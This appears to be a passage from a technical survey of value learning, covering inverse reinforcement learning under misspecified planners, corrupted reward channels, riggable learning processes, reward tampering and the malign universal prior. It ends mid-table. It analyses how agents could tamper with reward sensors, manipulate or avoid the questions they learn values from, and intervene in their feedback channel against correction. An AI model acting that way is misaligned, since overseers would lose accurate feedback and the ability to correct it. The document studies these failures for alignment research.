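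Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks progress in cognitive science may show that the question was not well defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports that possibility by arguing that people have values they cannot measure on one scale and construct some of their preferences as they go along. If so, even the broadest class of reward functions may contain no function that captures what a person wants.

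### Errors in an assumed planner

Designers who assume one particular planner may choose the wrong one, but if they allow many planners, the agent may be unable to tell the person's goals from their mistakes.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the risk of assuming the wrong planner. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. A machine that instead assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

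This planner is badly wrong, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even a nearly correct planner does not, in general, guarantee a nearly correct reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions have a distance of about 0.5.

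They prove that arbitrarily small errors in predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences for any planner that turns small changes in reward into small changes in behaviour, as the Boltzmann model does. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person who prefers A to B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one person for the other. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't remove the problem, because a designer can add large shaping terms to the reward that have no effect on behaviour.

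Skalse and Abate also considered errors in the discount factor. Suppose the agent assumes that the traveller going to the coast has γ = 0.9, but the true value is 0.95. The true reward function gives 1 for the direct journey and 0 for each leg of the journey with a stopover. At γ = 0.9, a function that still gives 1 for the direct journey but −90 and +100 for the two legs fits the traveller's choices just as well. If the agent adopts this function and then learns the true discount factor, it will calculate that the stopover journey is worth 5 and the direct journey only 1.

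A smaller error in γ can cause equally large mistakes. If the true discount factor is 0.901, a stopover with legs of −4,500 and +5,000 is still worth 5, but the assumed discount factor makes it worth 0. Skalse and Abate proved that for any error in γ, however small, the designer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 without restricting the class of reward functions. The same is true if the agent is slightly wrong about what the person expects each action to lead to. Errors in β, by contrast, never change the ranking of policies.

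These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions can break the guarantee. A universal prior may do better on average, since a function with rewards of −4,500 and +5,000 usually needs a longer program than one with zeros. Skalse and Abate describe how this could work: the agent will probably infer something close to the true reward function if that function is probably simple, the agent looks for a simple one, and the assumed planner is robust for all simple functions. But they do not prove that any standard planner meets the last condition, and people's real objectives may not be simple.

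Experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) are more encouraging. Assuming the wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the assumed planner became more accurate. A bias can even help if the agent models it correctly. In one example, a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so the agent learns nothing about those rewards. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the agent where it is.

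Researchers have therefore tried to make planners more realistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews models of people who take risks differently or who become less patient as a reward gets closer. A planner for the second group also has to specify whether they foresee their own changes of mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that each case has its own version of potential shaping, so some ambiguity about the reward remains even if the planner is right.

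### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data instead. They simulated people moving through small grid worlds, each with seven reward squares. Some of these people were rational, some overestimated or underestimated risks, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a version that made random errors, for twelve types in all. They used a neural network to represent the planner.

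The researchers tried two ways around the theorem that any reward function fits any policy. In the first, the network learned how the person planned from 7,000 tasks with known goals, and then inferred the goals in 1,000 other tasks. In the second, the network was given no goals but started as a nearly rational planner, and then learned the person's biases and goals together. The table gives the reward a machine would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum. It also gives the share of a rational person's actions that the network predicted correctly after the grid's walls had moved.

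| Method | Reward, average over all twelve types | Reward, rational person | Correct predictions, rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting near rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and goals together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

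The last row illustrates Christiano's point. Without an assumption about rationality, the network predicted behaviour best, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless. Either assumption was enough to prevent this failure.

In the experiment, the more flexible method did worse than an exact model of rational planning when the person was rational. The exact model, used in place of the network, recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known goals. But for a person who made random errors, the exact model recovered only 8.7%, while the learned planner recovered 91.4%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner. Better networks could reduce that loss.

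It is less clear that the method would work for real people. It requires a person to have the same biases in tasks with known and unknown goals, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption because people use different rules of thumb in different areas. Someone also has to know the goals in the tasks where they are treated as known. We may be fairly sure that a chess player wants to win, but we rely on a shared understanding of games to know this, since the moves alone do not prove it.

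### Normative assumptions and richer evidence

No amount of observation can establish which reward functions are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about these matters normative assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorems apply to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

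Suppose the smoker says, "I don't want to smoke, alone or in company." Without further assumptions, this statement is just more behaviour, and an indifferent planner could produce it as easily as any other. But if the designer assumes that what people calmly say about their own preferences is usually true, the statement counts strongly against every pair in the table except the sensible one. This assumption will mislead the agent when people lie or deceive themselves, so the designer has to decide how much to trust it.

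Armstrong later made such assumptions the basis of a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes an approach in which the AI does most of the preference inference, while people provide the definitions, the assumptions and the method for combining those preferences into a utility function. This is much less work for people than writing the utility function themselves, but a mistake in the assumptions could affect everything the AI infers from them.

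Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge, which is a complete map from an agent's inputs to its outputs, from knowledge of the agent's internal mechanisms. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the difference matters. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob is behaving as if he has that pair. Alice calls his bet.

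She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will win because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If we could see that she called because she had calculated from the cards that her chance of winning was high, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

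This evidence also depends on an assumption about what the parts of a program or brain represent. A variable in a computer program for Alice might be named "probability of winning", but someone has to check that it represents this probability. Nothing in a human brain has a label, so researchers would first have to establish which activity represents a belief and which represents a desire. Evidence about the brain could still narrow down the planners considerably, because the indifferent planner poorly describes a brain that compares the expected results of several actions.

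Recent work on inferring rewards and rationality together adds more practical assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects methods from economics and machine learning for inferring both preferences and beliefs from behaviour. It also reports a proof that observations from several sufficiently different environments can guarantee good decisions in new ones, even if they do not fully identify the reward function.

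*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who pay little attention to some features of a task, such as the distance to an obstacle, when they demonstrate it to a robot. The robot uses a separate β for each feature instead of one β for everything. After the first demonstrations, it asks the person to pay attention to particular features and demonstrate the task again. It then assumes a high β for those features and a low β for the others, while the reward function stays the same.

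The request gives the robot information that the first demonstrations could not. If the person behaves differently after being asked to attend to an obstacle, the robot can attribute the earlier behaviour to inattention instead of indifference. This works only if the request changes the person's attention but not their goals. The high and low values of β also had to be chosen using simulated people whose true reward functions were already known.

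## Feedback channels that can be corrupted

Errors in feedback can come from the device or program that carries it to the agent, as well as from the person who gives it. A sensor may fail in one room, a scoring program may contain a bug, or an agent may find a way to change its own readings. More data from the same source does not average these errors out, because they recur whenever the agent is in the same situation, and the agent's own choices affect how often that happens.

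### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model these cases as a corrupt reward decision process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a true reward function Ṙ that gives every state a number between 0 and 1. Those are the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The new part is a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in state s into the reward that the agent observes there:

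R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

Where the channel works, the corruption function Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example of corruption, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1 whatever the true reward. In another, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. This scored about 20% more than winning, but the agent lost every race.

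The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for someone who knows the whole process from the start. Its worst-case regret over a class of processes is its largest regret in any of them.

Maximising the observed reward can lead to very high regret. Everitt and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm on a grid with four squares worth 0.9 each and one corrupt square that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. After a million steps, the algorithm had averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009.

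### Why no agent can do well in every case

A Bayesian agent could have a prior over both unknown functions and try to learn which rewards to trust. Everitt and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general. Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Each process then has a twin with the true rewards flipped and a corruption function that reverses the flip:

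Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x)

The observed rewards are identical in both processes, because C⁻ₛ(1 − Ṙ(s)) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)). The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, however it learns. At every step, its true rewards in the two processes add up to one, so over t steps they add up to t.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest total true reward that any policy can earn in the first process, and let G be what the agent earns. Its regret is M − G. In the twin, the best possible total is t − m and the agent earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have in the first process. Applying this to the process with the greatest M − m shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the maximum.

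Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per minute in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen. If the readings are correct, it loses 0.8 for each minute it spends in the kitchen instead of the shower. In the twin, the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, so it loses 0.8 for each minute in the shower. A robot that spends half its time in each place loses an average of 0.4 per minute in either case, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

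A universal prior would break the tie by giving the two processes different weights, but it does not generally favour the true one. The flip adds only a few bits to a program, so the twin is never much less probable than the original. A program that calculates the true reward and then corrupts it can also, with a small addition, serve as a program for the observed reward. The hypothesis that the signal is right everywhere is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the true explanation, and it may be shorter. For the robot, "standing in the shower is excellent" is a short theory that fits every reading, and more readings of the same kind will not count against it. The planner-reward pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann studied have the same problem.

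### A Bayesian agent with only a few corrupt states

The theorem allows any corruption, which is more pessimistic than most real situations require. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that should make the task easy. At most q states are corrupt, and the designers may know that some other states are safe. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are also common among the states not known to be safe. At least half of these states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90% have 0.1 or more, and so on.

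They then consider two Bayesian agents that give every process in the class a positive prior probability. The first maximises the observed reward. The second maximises the expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, as a value learner should. Their Theorem 16 shows that even with these assumptions, and with as few as two corrupt states, there are classes in which both agents have an average regret per step that approaches

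1 − 1/n

where n is the number of states not known to be safe.

For example, there might be ten such states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting all of them, the second agent settles on the one with the highest expected true reward, which might be the state that shows 1. The class also contains a process with the same readings in which this state is really worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in that process, so the assumptions hold, but the agent stays in the state that shows 1 forever and gets 0.9 less true reward at every step than it could. An agent that distrusted readings of 1 and settled on the state that shows 0.8 would fail in a similar process where that state is corrupt.

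For the second agent, the proof requires a condition on the prior. In at least one process, once the agent has seen the reward in every state, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Without such a state, there is no particular place to put the corruption. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors meet this condition in any non-trivial class, although some highly uniform ones may not. A universal prior is unlikely to be an exception, because it favours short programs and so is far from uniform.

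This worst-case result shows that some process in the class defeats the agent, but the agent may have good reason to consider that process improbable. If it assigns the bad process a probability of one in 1,000 and expects no regret in the others, it expects to lose only 0.0009 per step. No other policy would do better under the agent's prior.

How reassuring that is depends on how well the prior describes corruption. Suppose 990 of 1,000 states have working sensors and true rewards of at most 0.9, while ten have broken sensors that always read 1. If the agent knows that 1% of sensors are broken but expects their readings to look like those of working sensors, it will go to one of those ten states and remain 99% sure that the reward is real. An agent searching for high rewards will end up where corruption inflates them. It could allow for this if it knew about it, but that knowledge would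 have to come from its prior or another source of evidence.

### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being there, so it has nothing to check an inflated reading against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For instance, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone how useful it is to stand in the shower.

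In the formal version, an agent in state s receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, or a blank if it cannot observe that state from s. Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. At most q states are corrupt, and reports received in any other state are always correct.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. In both states, it receives reports that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either report were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent knows that both reports are true. Without decoupling, each state would report only its own reward, and the agent would see 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It could then rule out only the case where both readings were wrong, which would leave three possible reward functions.

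More generally, the agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, five sources are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the other three must agree. The average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward then falls to zero. This is a success for a prior with full support, since the same agent could fail completely when it could observe each state's reward only from that state.

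The proof guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but not a short one. Its upper bound on the expected number of steps is

4 D |A|^(2D) |S|³

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the longest expected journey between two states when the agent takes the best route. For a five-by-five grid with five actions and D = 8, this is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The bound is so large because the agent in the proof explores at random, and a more sensible explorer would need far fewer steps.

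Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several ways of learning values. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. Learning from stories could plausibly meet it, because the agent can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Learning from careful human evaluations could too, because the agent can receive them in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work. Everitt and colleagues consider assistance games borderline, because a person's action mostly provides information about states within easy reach.

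Their example has two rooms. Whenever the robot is in the second room, it sees the person choose the action that suggests a preference for that room. The person may prefer it, or may prefer the first room while the robot misperceives the action. Everitt and colleagues choose the effects of the actions so that both hypotheses predict the same movements between the rooms, and nothing the robot sees in the first room helps it tell them apart. If the robot initially considers corruption the less likely explanation, it stays in the second room forever, even if the person prefers the first. The example counters the argument that assistance games are immune because the robot has no interest in corrupting its evidence. But it requires a more elaborate setup than the shower example, so robots in assistance games may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners.

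Majority voting also works only if the sources err independently. If everyone wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, the robot will receive the same false report in every room. Everitt and colleagues accept that human biases require a different analysis. A universal prior has a related problem, because it includes hypotheses in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. No report can refute these hypotheses, so the designer has to exclude them or make them very improbable, which makes the prior less broad.

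### Agents that influence what they learn

In these models, the corruption is a fixed feature of each state. An agent that asks questions while it works can also influence the answers by choosing whom to ask, when, and how to phrase the question, or it can avoid asking. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls it "motivated value selection" when an agent manipulates the process by which it acquires its values.

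He illustrates the problem with an agent that gives equal probability to two objectives, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which objective is correct, and the answer would resolve its uncertainty.

An agent that judged the future by its present beliefs would not ask, for the same reason that the drone would not call before its delivery. Dewey's value learner does ask, because it values asking at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it didn't ask, it would cause three deaths, which it values at only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

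But suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1. If the agent's beliefs about the objectives stay at 50% until it hears the answer, not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

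An ordinary Bayesian could not be in this position with a factual question. If it knows that tomorrow's evidence will raise the probability of rain to 90%, the probability is already 90% today. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about values, so that no action a can change the expected future probability that an objective u is correct:

E[ P(u is correct | a) ] = P(u is correct)

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still learn, since an answer may move the probability from 50% to 0% or 100%, but it cannot plan for the probability to move in a particular direction.

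The condition is too weak. Suppose the agent gives 50% probability to each of two objectives, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to make the easy one, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it knows that if it asks, it will hear that the correct objective is the hard one. It would then expect only 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet each objective still has an expected probability of 50%, as the condition requires. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to hold given any fact h, such as the fact that cakes are easy. An agent that knows what it would hear must then believe, before asking, that if cakes are easy, the correct objective is the one that counts deaths. He admits that it is unclear how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and that the condition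 may be too strong to be useful.

His alternative is to compensate the agent for changes of objective. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 3 if it keeps its present objective and 1, measured by the new objective, if it switches. When its objective changes, it receives a constant bonus of 2, so it expects 3 either way and has no reason to prevent or encourage the change. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a family of such methods, which make simple changes to the agent's reward and do not require people to understand the whole reward function. However, Armstrong's agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present objective, and it has no motive to protect the mechanism through which people change its objective.

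### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter apply the principle of conserved expectations to an agent that learns a utility function from rewards. The agent uses its beliefs B to predict what will happen, including any tampering with the reward sensor. B(s | a) is the probability of reaching state s after action a, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. Its beliefs C about the true utility function start from a prior C(u), and it updates them by treating each observed reward as the true utility of the current state.

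Without further constraint, this agent is no better than an ordinary reinforcement learner. After it observes reward r in state s, the only utility functions left are those that give s a utility of exactly r, so the agent's expected utility for s is r whatever their probabilities. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is then the same as choosing the one with the highest expected reward. The agent therefore still gains by faking rewards, even though it treats them as evidence about utility.

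A chess example shows how. The agent can keep the game level or lose it, and it can also set its reward sensor. It considers two utility functions:

| | Prior probability | Level game | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

If the agent keeps the game tied, it gets 0 under both utility functions. If it loses on purpose and makes the sensor read +1, that reading rules out the first utility function, and the loss is then worth +1. So the agent loses deliberately, even though it initially thought losing was probably bad.

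The mistake lies in the mismatch between B and C. The agent predicts with certainty that the sensor will read +1, but its beliefs about utility give this reading a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if the two sets of beliefs agree about every possible reward in every state that the action might lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

This rules out the fixed sensor. With a working sensor, the agent expects a reading of −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, so losing has an expected value of −1/3 and the agent keeps the game level.

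The general proof takes one step. C(r | s) is the denominator in Bayes' rule for the utility functions. If it equals B(r | s), the two cancel when the agent averages its future beliefs over the rewards it expects, and the average is the prior C(u). The value of an allowed action is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The agent might still break its sensor by accident. A sensor stuck at 0 would even pass the test in a level game, where both utility functions predict 0.

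In their toy experiment, the agent could choose any of 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at +3. The constrained agent avoided those states, and under most settings its constraint allowed only states with a working sensor. The theorem and the experiment both cover a single action followed by a single reward, so they do not show what happens when an agent can spend many steps preparing to change its sensor.

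### Two broad priors that have to agree

The constraint requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor works, which is hard to ensure with a universal prior. With only ten utility functions, Everitt and Hutter could calculate C from B by solving linear equations, for which they needed two states where they knew the sensor worked. In general, this method requires at least as many such states as the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. With seven possible rewards and the million or so programs of up to 20 bits, it would require about 150,000 states. No finite number would be enough for an unlimited class of utility functions.

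The designer could instead start from C and construct a matching B. But this requires a model of how each state of the world changes the sensor's reading, which Everitt and Hutter fear would be too hard to specify in most cases. With such a model, the agent could maximise the expected undistorted reward without needing the constraint.

It remains open whether Solomonoff-style priors for B and C could agree closely enough. If the agent has to satisfy the constraint exactly, even a tiny disagreement could rule out every action. If it may deviate a little, it can use the margin to manipulate the evidence. In the chess example, suppose B and C may differ by up to ε in the probability of each reward. By moving that much probability from −1 to +1, the agent can raise the value of losing from −1/3 to −1/3 + 2ε. It still keeps the game level if ε is below 1/6, so a small tolerance does no harm here,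 but a much smaller one could matter when the actions are closer in value. Everitt and Hutter leave open how sensitive their result is to such approximations.

### Rigged and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, extend the analysis to agents that take many steps. They consider any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after a complete history of actions and observations. They call the rule unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the average reward function that it expects to learn. They call it uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment μ, which it gradually discovers:

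P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here h is the history, and the sum runs over the possible environments. Bayesian learning about a fixed objective has this form. Problems arise when the learning rule counts an answer as correct simply because the agent obtained it.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If their answers are independent, each with an equal chance of being "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, but the child's choice of parent may still determine the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can rig the result by asking the mother, because a banker's rewards are easier to earn.

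Armstrong and colleagues modelled this as a small grid. The money is one step north of the starting square, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's. The standard agent believes the first parent it asks and stays undecided if it asks nobody. The other agent pursues whatever the mother would say if it asked her, which they treat as the correct objective.

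| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its reward under the correct objective | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
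| They agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, even though going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this kind of waste is closely tied to rigging. If a learning process is unriggable, the best policy never gives up reward under all the reward functions at once, but for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy give up reward in this way.

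An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap goals, so that it will want the other side to win. With or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent chooses the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

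They also prove that every unriggable process has the same average reward functions, and so the same best policy, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. But the equivalent process may have a strange objective. In the example with independent parents, it can reward the agent with 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's reward in the world where both would say "banker". So even an objective that the agent cannot influence may be one that nobody intended.

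The second agent in the table represents a general remedy, defining the objective by what the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a sealed envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward function that someone will put in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If it must instead maximise the one they would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. But the agent then has to estimate what would have happened in a world it will never see, and its estimates depend on its prior. The remedy also conflicts with later correction. A learning process that people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to get much of it right in advance.

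### The signal or the state of the world

Even a carefully designed learner has to decide what the feedback is about. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that receives observations about its goal. When people send it a high reward because they like the state of the world, the agent can form two hypotheses: that its goal is to produce such states, or that its goal is to receive the signal. Both predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the feedback channel. If the agent tampers with the channel and sees a high reward, that reward is a false reading under the first hypothesis but a success under the second. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, and that the agent therefore has an incentive to intervene in how it receives its reward.

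Everitt and Hutter make a similar point in an appendix about broad classes of utility functions. Their constraint stops the agent from faking evidence, but some utility functions assign value to the faked reading itself. Such a function always matches the observed reward, whether or not the sensor works. The class of all computable utility functions includes functions like this, though a narrower class can exclude them.

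The harm depends on how probable the agent considers the hypothesis that its goal is the signal rather than the state of the world. Suppose honest work is worth 0.9 under both hypotheses, while tampering is worth 1 if the goal is the signal and 0 otherwise. Tampering is then better only if the signal hypothesis has a probability above 90%. If honest work is worth only 0.3, a probability above 30% is enough. If the agent can tamper without neglecting its work or being stopped, any probability above zero is enough. The same agent could therefore behave well on easy tasks and tamper with its reward on hard ones.

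Everitt and Hutter suggest that the prior weight of these functions may be too small to matter, and that the class of all computable utility functions may carry no substantial risk. That depends partly on what the programs take as input. If they take the agent's sensor history, a program that returns the reward signal is among the shortest. For agents that model the world directly, Everitt and Hutter propose utility functions that add up scores for each small part of the world's description. A sensor is only a small part of that description, so tampering with it changes the total very little. This works only if people care about all parts of the world roughly equally, which seems a poor description of most human objectives.

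Cohen and colleagues also discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short planning horizons, imitation of people, aversion to risk and inverse reinforcement learning, and have concerns about each. In an article for The Decoder, a news site about AI, they argue that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. This claim is much stronger than the one about evidence, and it also holds only if the agent can overcome human resistance and would gain from doing so.

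One objection is that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that wants reward. People can know that a drug would give them intense pleasure and still refuse it, because they care about other things and expect the drug to change what they care about. A trained system could likewise understand its reward channel without wanting to control it. It might still interfere with the channel to stop further training from changing its goals, so the objection casts more doubt on why a system would interfere than on whether it would. The objection is also weaker against a value learner with a universal prior, which is designed to maximise expected utility over every hypothesis in its class, including the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal itself.

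## Hypotheses that contain agents with goals of their own

A universal prior includes programs that simulate whole worlds, and some of those worlds could contain intelligent beings who choose what the program outputs. A program is a malign hypothesis if it predicts past data well because such beings want to influence whoever uses the prior. Nobody designs the misleading hypotheses described earlier, such as "standing in the shower is excellent", which fits a robot's readings only because its sensor is broken. Christiano argued in 2016 that malign hypotheses might hold most of the probability when people use a universal prior for important decisions. Xu developed the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

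### How a short program could contain a rival

The universal prior favours short programs, however long they take to run. Xu considers four programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the whole universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. The programs that simulate more take far longer to run, but they may be shorter, because the early universe may be much easier to describe than the Earth today, even after we add instructions for finding the person. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, the fourth program might be the shortest.

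Xu compares this with an awkward version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and call the command that executes it. If the awkward language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

Simple rules can produce complicated worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and the rules fit in a few bytes. Xu thinks that intelligent life would probably evolve in some such universes and gradually gain control of them. These beings could discover that their physics is simple, and conclude that a universal prior gives weight to programs that simulate their world.

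Such a program also needs a rule for turning events in the simulated world into output. Xu's example is a program that simulates our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control this program's output by moving iron. The rule is complicated, so the program has little weight, but agents who wanted influence would look for the simplest rules and could send the same message through several at once.

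The agents would want to gain resources in other universes. If someone there uses a universal prior to decide which program to write and run next, the agents could try to influence that choice so that the program serves them. They would look for people who face important decisions, work out what data those people have seen, and arrange for their own world to output the same data until the decisive moment, then something different.

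One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the agents decide to switch as a result of the same simple laws that produced them, so the program doesn't have to specify the switch separately.

Solomonoff's error bound still applies, so a malign hypothesis loses probability when people observe that it was wrong. But a single wrong prediction may be enough to serve the agents' goals if people act on it, and some predictions are never tested. Suppose the hypothesis predicts that refusing a certain plan will lead to disaster. If people then carry out the plan, they never find out what refusing would have done. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works the same way, but it requires a badly chosen reference machine.

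### Counting the bits

The intended hypothesis, the program that people would want to find, also loses prior weight for its length. It has to describe the laws and starting conditions of our universe and then locate one particular sensor in it. A malign hypothesis has to describe a universe that produces agents and a rule for reading that universe's output. It loses further weight if few such universes produce agents who want to influence this particular decision.

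Xu estimates about 4 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for the output rule. He rounds this up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern has the least support, because nobody has shown that any pattern on an eight-by-eight square of cells leads to intelligent life.

Xu compares these numbers with the amount of data people would have observed before using the prior for an important decision, which he puts at a million bytes or more. He concludes that every program that still fits the data would be at least that long, leaving plenty of room to describe agents with the right motives. This does not follow, because a short program can generate a million bytes of observations. The relevant comparison is with the length of the shortest ordinary program that fits the same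 data.

The agents also have an advantage that Christiano and others call the anthropic update. They can ignore anyone whose reference machine makes the agents' universe look complicated or whose decisions don't matter. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion reference machines would suit the agents, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. If so, the agents can concentrate on these cases and raise the weight of their predictions there by a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

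The table shows how the two sides might compare. The numbers are invented.

| What the program has to specify | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of a universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 300 bits | 60 bits |
| Agents who guess this rule and choose to use it | – | 40 bits |
| This decision, among all those the agents want to influence | – | 100 bits |
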